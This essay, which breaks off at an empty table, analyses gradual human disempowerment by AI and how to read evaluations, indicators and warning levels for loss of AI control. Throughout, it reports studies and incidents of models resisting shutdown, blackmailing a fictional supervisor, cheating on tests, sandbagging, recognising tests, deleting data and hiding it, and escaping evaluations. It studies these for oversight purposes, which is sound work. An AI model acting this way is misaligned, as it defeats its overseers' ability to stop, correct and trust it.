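An organisation can take decisions back from AI only if it still employs people who can make them, and it may have less and less reason to employ them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this worry to whole societies, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people, and that AI weakens this need.

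### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on their work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content even when no election is near. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

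If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and ministries that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another as a result. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that make workers easier to replace. In the worst outcome, people can't influence events or even secure what they need to survive.

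Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they become less able to meet their own needs. Economic growth can hide a relative loss. If people receive 90 of an economy's 100 units of income today and 180 of its 1,000 units later, their income doubles but their share falls from 90% to 18%.

| | Relative loss | Absolute loss | Metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
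|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well but make few of the important economic decisions | People can't afford necessities in a rich economy | Labour's share of income; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI |
| Culture | AI makes most of what people read and watch | Popular ideas and habits harm the people who adopt them | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
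| State | Citizens get good services but have little say | The state stops protecting citizens' basic interests | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic procedures still change outcomes |

Some of these metrics are harder to interpret than others. The complexity of laws, for example, is meant to show whether people can still understand them, but tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces them, and where the tipping points are.

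### Objections and replies

People who lost their wages could still have other income. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans would still own the capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, the essay predicts that a few people would become extremely powerful, not that everyone would lose power.

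One reply is that property and taxation depend on a state to enforce them, and that state might no longer need the owners. People can also own something in name only. Britain's tax authority is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend the revenue. However, English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the history of the monarchy is weak evidence that people would give up power without a fight.

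The essay also argues that people would keep control of culture because they would still be its customers. But people's tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of it can change what people want. This is Lukes's problem again, and it means sales figures can't show whether people still control culture.

According to the essay, the argument works best if AI systems are at least somewhat misaligned. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to wiser, well-aligned systems could be good. These judgments depend heavily on what "aligned" means, since a system could do exactly what a ministry wants and still serve the public badly. A national average could rise while a few people gain and most lose, which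 is a reason to report results by group.

Finally, people might notice the decline and stop it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, societies move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked conflict and organised resistance. The paper adds that the expectation of advanced AI could alone cause upheaval, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

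This is a good argument against treating displacement as inevitable, but people can resist a slow loss only if they can see it and still have some bargaining power. The argument also suggests that a register of the tasks AI takes over should include the tasks people take back. Otherwise, the register will show displacement only increasing, whatever happens.

### What adoption figures leave out

A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's growing influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. It is explicitly about gradual disempowerment, but it tracks AI's influence, so Bales's argument that AI can gain power without people losing any applies here too.

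Usage surveys have a similar limitation, and their results also vary with the question asked. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, in a two-year study the polling company Gallup helped run, 28% of US employees said they use AI at least once a week.

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on another national survey, which found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. But AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, the average user spends about 14% of their working time with AI, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

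None of these figures shows who gained power. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users describe gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to hold good jobs already. A simple comparison with non-users would therefore credit AI with some advantages that users already had. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing. They may be using that time to think, or just to approve drafts.

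The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the problem that many proposed metrics don't distinguish using AI from losing power to it. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost any power that matters, and many people will see the change as a benefit. Even one person can experience both effects, which a survey that only counts users would miss. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had made it possible to build apps that once seemed out of reach, but also described worrying about accepting whatever the model suggests.

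The post suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do and get the result they had in mind. An artist who can produce the specific picture they imagined has power over it, while someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results is more like a curator. It also suggests interviews and self-reports, but a study of real conversations gives reason to be careful with people's own assessments.

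### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

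A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest in three categories as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

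| Category | What counts as severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

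Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each category. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The rates are approximate. The AI's ratings were reportedly within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy test with only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The filter also dropped roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

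Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted or inauthentic action in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. They also count conversations rather than people, so they don't show whether the harm was spread across many users or concentrated in a few.

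Users liked these conversations, which is the most useful finding for choosing indicators. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction scores could therefore rise as people's judgement got worse.

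Training AI to please users may not encourage disempowering replies. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

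The study doesn't show whether institutions need people less, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect human values. Researchers would have to follow organisations over several years to detect this.

### Four indicators for an organisation

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. These indicators measure how people and AI share the work, which adoption figures leave out. A *withdrawal test* also directly checks whether an organisation could still do the work if it switched the AI off for a week.

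| Indicator | Unit | Data source | Sign of loss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Rejected recommendations per 100 | Decision logs | Falling | The AI may be making fewer mistakes |
| Time to decide | Median minutes per file | Software timestamps | Falling | Better summaries may save reading time |
| Scope of authority | Number of listed decision types in which AI recommends or acts | System permissions and contracts | Rising | One broad permission can matter more than ten narrow ones |
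| Withdrawal test | Share of a normal week's work completed, and share of it done correctly | A live test, with experts checking the results | Either share falling | Staff can cope for a week by working late or postponing hard cases |

**Overrides.** The override rate depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on people's attention:

override rate = (AI error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct recommendations × share of those wrongly rejected)

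In a hypothetical example, an AI system is wrong on 8% of files. Officials catch 90% of its errors and wrongly reject 1% of its good recommendations, so they override about 8.1% of recommendations. If the AI's error rate halves, the override rate falls to about 4.6%. If the AI stays the same but officials catch only half as many errors, the override rate falls to about 4.5%. The override rate alone would therefore barely distinguish an improvement in the AI from a decline in human oversight.

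The office therefore also needs the test with deliberately wrong recommendations, which the forum post proposes as well. A commenter on the post warns that such a test will mostly cover failures that testers expect. The commenter also warns that an organisation may respond slowly to a problem its staff correctly report, or ignore it for fear of liability. So the log should also show whether each override stood and how long the office took to fix the fault that prompted it.

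**Time to decide.** The office should report the share of decisions made in less time than it takes to read the file, as well as the median time, because a median can look normal even when nobody read some of the files. Timestamps can also overstate reading time, because a file may stay open while the official is at lunch. The office can check whether officials spend longer on long or complicated files. If a two-page claim and a 60-page claim both take four minutes, officials are probably not reading the longer one.

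**Scope of authority.** The count is comparable over time only if the list of decision types stays fixed. For each type, the office can record whether the AI gives information, recommends a decision, acts unless somebody stops it, or acts alone. The office should also record the share of claims that AI settles alone. This share is directly relevant to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues because it shows how much work would continue if every official went on strike. As it rises, officials lose bargaining power, however skilled they are.

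**Withdrawal.** When an office works for a week without AI, the accuracy of its decisions is more informative than their number, because accuracy shows whether officials can still judge a claim for themselves. A slow week isn't proof of disempowerment, since most offices would also struggle without electricity. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not lost power in their sense of the term.

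The office could run the test at short notice with randomly chosen teams, so that managers can't pick their most experienced people for it. It should count postponed cases as unfinished and keep paying existing claimants.

### A yearly record for the benefits office

All figures below are invented. The office normally decides 1,000 claims a week, and its record uses a fixed list of 20 decision types.

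| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that officials override | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Deliberate errors that officials catch | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| Median time per file | 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Decision types in which AI recommends or acts | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Decision types taken back from AI since the previous column | – | 1 | 0 |
| Claims that AI settles alone | 0% | 8% | 35% |
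| Claims completed in the week without AI | 700 | 500 | 250 |
| Share of those decided correctly | 94% | 92% | 81% |

The overrides became less accurate between year 1 and year 6, but a manager who looked only at the first row would report no change, because the override rate stayed at 5% and the agreement rate at 95%. If the AI is wrong on 5% of files, and its real errors are as easy to spot as the deliberate ones, about one override in ten is a mistake in year 1 and one in five in year 6.

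Officials spend less time on each file but catch fewer errors, so the shorter time is not an improvement. The drop from 700 claims to 250 is ambiguous, because the office may have cut staff as the software took over more of the work. The fall in accuracy from 94% to 81% is less ambiguous, because it is too large to be chance if experts checked every decision, although the claims may have become harder. To rule that out, the office could include the same set of closed cases in every test. A rule for dating a gradual decline could then use the accuracy on those cases.

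A second office might have the same scope of authority and the same nine-minute median in year 6, but still catch 90% of errors and decide 94% of claims correctly without AI. Its officials would have become faster without losing their judgement. The two offices would look identical in a usage survey because everyone in both uses AI every day.

Neither record covers the claimants, who may be getting faster decisions while losing any real chance to contest them. Each office could check this by also recording the share of appeals that reach an official with authority to change the result, and how often that official changes it.

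## Reading model evaluations as evidence

The benefits office's yearly record covers only what has already happened there. A developer about to release a model, or a ministry about to buy it, has no such record and relies mostly on *evaluations*, in which researchers give the model predetermined tasks and score its behaviour.

### Capability, propensity and exposure

A *capability* evaluation shows whether a model can do something when it tries, and a *propensity* evaluation shows how often it does so when it has a choice. Neither shows *exposure*, which is whether the setting where people use the model would let it do harm.

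Stix and colleagues break exposure into three parts. The *deployment context* is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. The system's *affordances* are its resources and opportunities to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Its *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. In the database case, the context was coding work for a live business, the affordance was a connection to the production database, and the agent evidently had permission to delete data. The code freeze was only an instruction, so it left that permission in place. When Replit separated development from production databases, it removed the affordance, which helps regardless of which model runs the agent.

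Stix and colleagues focus on exposure because researchers understand capabilities and propensities less well. An auditor can also check much of a model's exposure from contracts and system settings, without testing the model. Exposure matters even for well-behaved models, since Stix and colleagues expect occasional malfunctions even if developers solve alignment.

The three kinds of evidence combine roughly like this:

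expected harmful events = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance of success

Exposure determines the number of opportunities, propensity the chance of an attempt, and capability the chance of success. Suppose a company's agent does 10,000 tasks a month and can reach live data in 200 of them, or 2%. If, in 1% of those 200 tasks, it ignores an instruction to leave the data alone, and half of its attempts succeed, the company should expect one harmful event a month. The next version might ignore the instruction half as often, and so look safer in an evaluation. But if the company gives that version access to live data in 20% of tasks, the expected number of harmful events rises to five a month.

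These quantities can affect each other, because a model may behave differently when a harmful shortcut is available. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a test environment that varies unsafe opportunities separately from the pressure on the model to reach its goal, and always leaves a legitimate way to finish the task.

Tests of obedience would not flag the loyal-AI case, because a system that carries out every order would get top marks.

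### How good the published evidence is

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control. They left out passive loss, so their results don't apply to the benefits office. They judged each study on three kinds of validity. An evaluation has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what it is named after. It has *content validity* if it covers all the important parts of what it is named after, and *external validity* if its results carry over to real use.

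Three of the authors separately scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority view stood. Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 pairs of study and property and 75 scores. A fixed rule turned the scores for each pair into a label:

- If any score was "insufficient", the evidence was *speculative*.
- If most scores were "caution", it was *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*, depending on which way the findings pointed.
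- If at least two scores were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", it was *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*.

Each property then received the best label that any of its studies had, unless other studies pointed the opposite way. If the two sides were about equal, the property was labeled speculative.

| Property | Studies for / against | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting alone | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Mostly narrow technical tasks |
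| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | No test of the whole process against realistic obstacles |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been random |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Controlled settings |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or prompts |
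| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises |
| Situational awareness: knowing about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Memorised test questions can look like awareness |
| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Strong prompting |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and can't be translated into a probability such as 10%. A likely danger that researchers have studied badly would get a low label, possibly lower than that of an unlikely danger they have studied better.

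Under this rule, adding more weak studies also cannot raise a rating. Goal misgeneralisation has one supporting study and strategic deception has six, yet both are rated weakly plausible. Six studies with different flaws are stronger evidence than one, so the number of studies matters as well as the rating. But Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the count may overstate the evidence.

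External validity was the most consistent weakness, rated "caution" in 24 of the 25 pairs and "insufficient" in the other. This may never improve for the most dangerous properties, because nobody could responsibly release a self-copying model to see how far it spreads. The lack of "highly plausible" labels is therefore partly due to limits on what researchers can safely do.

All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. Their kappa was only 0.24, partly because nearly 79% of the individual ratings were "caution". Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.67. Even that may overstate how much they agreed independently, because all three could see the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws. With stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would be speculative. More generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible and move situational awareness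 from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. If a 2025 model could do something dangerous, its successors probably can too, but if it couldn't, that is only weak evidence that a model from late 2026 can't. The negative findings on autonomous replication and situational awareness are therefore the most outdated. Propensities can change in either direction, since developers may train an undesirable tendency out of a model or accidentally train one in.

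### One experiment, three questions

Palisade Research's 2025 shutdown tests show how to apply the three kinds of validity. Models worked through simple maths problems until a notice warned that the machine would shut down when they asked for the next problem. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reported the number of runs out of 100 in which the model interfered with the shutdown.

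| Model | Without an instruction to allow shutdown | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

Palisade later extended the test to 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the results. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

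The test is a good measure of whether a model puts its task ahead of a shutdown request when the prompt doesn't settle which comes first, but a poor measure of a drive for self-preservation, because a model that was only trying to finish its maths would behave the same way. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two explanations. When they made the priority clear and told three models how to comply, all resistance stopped, even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task. These results favour the simpler explanation, that the models resisted in order to finish the task, although they might still have a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides.

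The test has limited content validity because it covers only a model's reaction to an imminent shutdown, not quieter forms of self-preservation such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance.

External validity is limited too. Thirteen models are a reasonable sample, but they all did the same harmless task in an artificial setting. Thorstad argues that the results therefore give little support to claims about systems resisting shutdown during a catastrophe.

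On the scale Uuk and colleagues use, the narrow claim about priorities would probably score "reasonable", "caution" and "caution", making it weakly plausible. The claim about a survival drive would be speculative because construct validity for it is arguably insufficient.

Thorstad also attributes most of the problem to Grok 4, because clear instructions nearly eliminated it in the other models. This is a fair point about survival drives, but it is less reassuring for a user. The EU wording requires that people be able to shut a model down *reliably*, and a user who didn't think to add the extra sentence would have failed to shut down o3 most of the time.

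The concern also applies to later models. Fortune (2026) reported a study in which researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model. Because their own survival was not at stake, the study measures something different from Palisade's and can't show whether resistance has risen or fallen since 2025.

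Newer models also did badly on an 82-task Carnegie Mellon benchmark, according to a secondhand account, Live in the Future's *CMU Tested 7 Frontier AI Models for Obedience*. All seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, overrode human control in some tasks, and the models that completed the most tasks overrode it most often. More capable models may have more chances to override someone if they get further into each task, so a comparison should count overrides per opportunity.

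### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

Much of the public evidence about new models comes from their developers, who publish test results in *system cards*. Thorstad recalls that the system card for Claude 4 caused a stir in 2025 because the model had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran controlled simulations on at least 14 models from six developers to look for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is, because researchers choose the scenarios most likely to produce it.

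Outside testers can use the same scenarios to test every company's models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested unreleased Claude models for signs that they would sabotage safety research, using simulations of work inside an AI company. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with a test of reward hacking, which it classifies as loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, similar to the database case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

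The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
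| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps are informative, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance. Each figure is also an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get the same 4% score as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by keeping it away from one kind of task, but this would not work for the second model.

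Cheating rates measured on single agents may not apply to teams of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated. A company that runs hundreds of agents together should therefore not estimate how many will cheat by multiplying a single-agent rate by the number of agents.

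Cheating also makes capability scores harder to interpret. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that finds the answers instead of solving the problem looks more capable than it is, at least at that problem. CyberScoop reports that the tendency to cheat in these tests was unrelated to capability, so newer models were not more likely to do it. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, cheating could become more harmful if people give more capable models more important work.

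Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the common inference that a model's behaviour on low-stakes tasks predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. One study in the review by Uuk and colleagues found a similar progression, but in less than 1% of runs. A model's cheating rate on low-stakes tasks is therefore a reason to run higher-stakes tests, but it is a poor substitute for them.

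Researchers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real events. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a matched version that lacks only the suspected cause. The system reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents using five current models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs but rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was absent. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. This design has better external validity than an invented crisis, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has already reported.

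### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, and they may behave differently when they do. The measured rate of misbehaviour then mixes two rates:

measured rate = (share of runs recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

In an invented example, a regulator restricts any model that disobeys in more than 2% of test runs. One model never disobeys when it recognises a test but does so in 5% of other runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 4% and the regulator restricts it. Its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of the tests, so its measured rate is 1% and it passes, although it is no safer in real use.

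A model that recognises it is being tested can also show the measured behaviour more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reasoned that the shutdown notice in DeepMind's version of the test was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. Capability scores can fall if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A threshold based on test scores can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. This affects the capability thresholds in company safety policies, and could also affect the seven behavioural indicators proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology if regulators look for them only in tests.

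Testers can report how many runs showed signs that the model recognised the test, but this is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Comparing test results with logs from ordinary use is a better check. If a model disobeys in 1% of tests and 5% of similar real tasks, testers need to compare the 5% figure with the threshold. Until such a comparison exists, a high rate of misbehaviour in tests can justify action, but a low rate can't show that a model is safe.

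### What a result can change

The severity grid is used to grade losses of people's power to direct, stop or refuse AI systems. Most evaluation results come from simulated failures, which don't take that power from anyone, so they can't change a grade.

| Result | Effect on the grade | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A system under test takes unauthorised action outside the test | Grade it as an incident | Find out who was affected |
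| A stop command fails in a drill on a system in real use | Grade the failure, with a scope of at least 1 | Find another way to stop the system |
| During an incident, a test on the same model shows that the planned remedy won't work | Raise reversibility if no other remedy has a date | Look for another remedy |
| A model shows a dangerous ability in a laboratory | None | Check whether any deployed copy has the affordances and permissions to use it |
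| A model cheats or disobeys in a simulation | None | Search real logs and test it in its actual setting |
| A model passes | None, and never a reduction | Check how many tests it recognised |

The first row already applies to the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the breach to OpenAI's agents and reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. The draft codebook for small incidents excludes tests, so it needs an exception for tests that affect outsiders.

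Incident records and test scores make up for each other's weaknesses. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Like other incident counts, these cases show that the behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but not how often. Test scores provide a rate, but it may not apply outside the test.

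In the escaped-copy case, the developer might find an old evaluation in which the same model copied itself to a second computer in a laboratory. That would be a good reason to search other companies' servers on day 1, but the scope score would stay at 1 unless the search found a copy that another organisation couldn't stop.

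## Setting warning levels and rules for escalation

An old test result might justify searching other companies' servers on the day a model escapes, but only if someone has already decided how much evidence a search requires. Intelligence agencies prepare for such decisions with a method called *indications and warning*, which emerged in the United States after the Second World War as a way to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups.

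In this method, an *indicator* is an event that analysts put on a watch list before they have seen it happen. An *indication* is evidence that it is happening. If "the other side recalls its soldiers from leave" is on the list, an intercepted recall order is an indication. Once the list is written, analysts can agree on how to respond to an indication before one appears.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to AI. Its watch list is based on interviews, two crisis exercises, and closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts.

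### Seven behaviours to watch for

| Indicator | Behaviour | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent records of reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or talking operators into granting access | Behaviour that changes with how easily a user is influenced |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Different answers in tests and in real use |
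| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining data, permissions or computers without authorisation | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but isn't the intended one | Poor results in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Unlogged changes to the model |

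Some indicators are much easier to observe than others. An unexpected network connection leaves a log entry, but identifying scheming requires a judgement about what the system was trying to do.

The categories also overlap. An agent that hides a mistake from its user has engaged in both self-preservation and deception, as the categories define them. If it was protecting a goal its user didn't share, it may also have been scheming. One act can therefore produce three indications, although it is only one piece of evidence.

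Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, research or real use, but some of their examples are stronger than others. A good example of goal misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that learned to collect coins at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coins, the agent ignored them and kept running right. A weaker example is a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, about 12% of which had security flaws. The models may have learned the wrong goal, but the flaws may also just reflect limited programming ability.

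### From Level 0 to Level 5

The indications feed into a colour-coded scale, modelled on public warnings such as the UK's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1: Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
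| 3: High | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; or behaviour becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4: Severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5: Emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm; or an AI system that has pursued the wrong goals on its own, with cascading effects on other systems |

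Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level, but their evidence rules out the two lowest because it includes the database case, which happened in real use. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili added that some of the behaviours were appearing in production systems, where people often dismissed them as "glitches".

### One incident at two levels

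The database case's level on the scale depends heavily on whether the deletion is treated as a single incident or as part of a pattern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as "isolated and quickly contained", which sounds like Level 2. But they discuss it together with an earlier test in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. They conclude that this kind of behaviour points to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The agent in the database case also concealed what it had done, and the deletion caused measurable harm.

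The case therefore meets three of the first four conditions for Level 4, failing only the one that requires "widespread" incidents. The published table separates these four conditions only with semicolons, which leaves unclear whether any one is enough or all four must hold. The case belongs at Level 4 if one is enough, but drops to Level 3 if all four are required, because two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3.

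The levels can misrank cases because the lower ones depend mostly on where people saw a behaviour, while the upper ones also depend on how much harm it did. Suppose an office agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, gives itself access to a colleague's calendar, and ignores the first request to stop. Somebody closes the program ten minutes later, and nothing is lost. This could count as Level 4 because three indicators appear in a single case. Now suppose software for distributing food aid learns to maximise delivery speed and stops sending food to remote villages. Even if people starve, this could count as Level 2 because it is one indicator in one place.

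The lower levels also assume a clear line between testing and real use. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes agents that broke out of evaluations and reached real systems that summer. Such an incident crosses that line, because it starts in a test, at Level 1, and ends on computers belonging to someone else.

In the interview, Verma gave a simpler rule, under which a case moves from Level 3 to Level 4 when people can no longer reverse the situation. The database case would stay below Level 4 because Jason Lemkin recovered his data. Reversibility is probably a better test than counting indicators, but it is not among the published conditions for Level 4. If this rule were used, harm would need a separate scale, such as the three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) by Stix and colleagues.

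The scale still has advantages. In the two crisis exercises, the institute found that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than AI researchers did. A minister can understand "Level 3" without knowing how a model works, and Verma argues that the levels help policymakers ask the right questions. The levels also give people a reason to record small incidents they might otherwise dismiss. Because Levels 1 to 3 don't require any harm, a warning can come early.

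Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't attach a specific action to any level, so two governments could agree that the world was at Level 3 and respond in completely different ways.

### Deciding when other countries need to know

Two months later, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) published a framework that does attach an outcome to each result. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They chose these from 27 candidates after reviewing AI laws and the rules for reporting disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and bank failures. The three possible outcomes are *escalation*, which mobilises other countries; an *alert*, which shares information or offers support; and no action.

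| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
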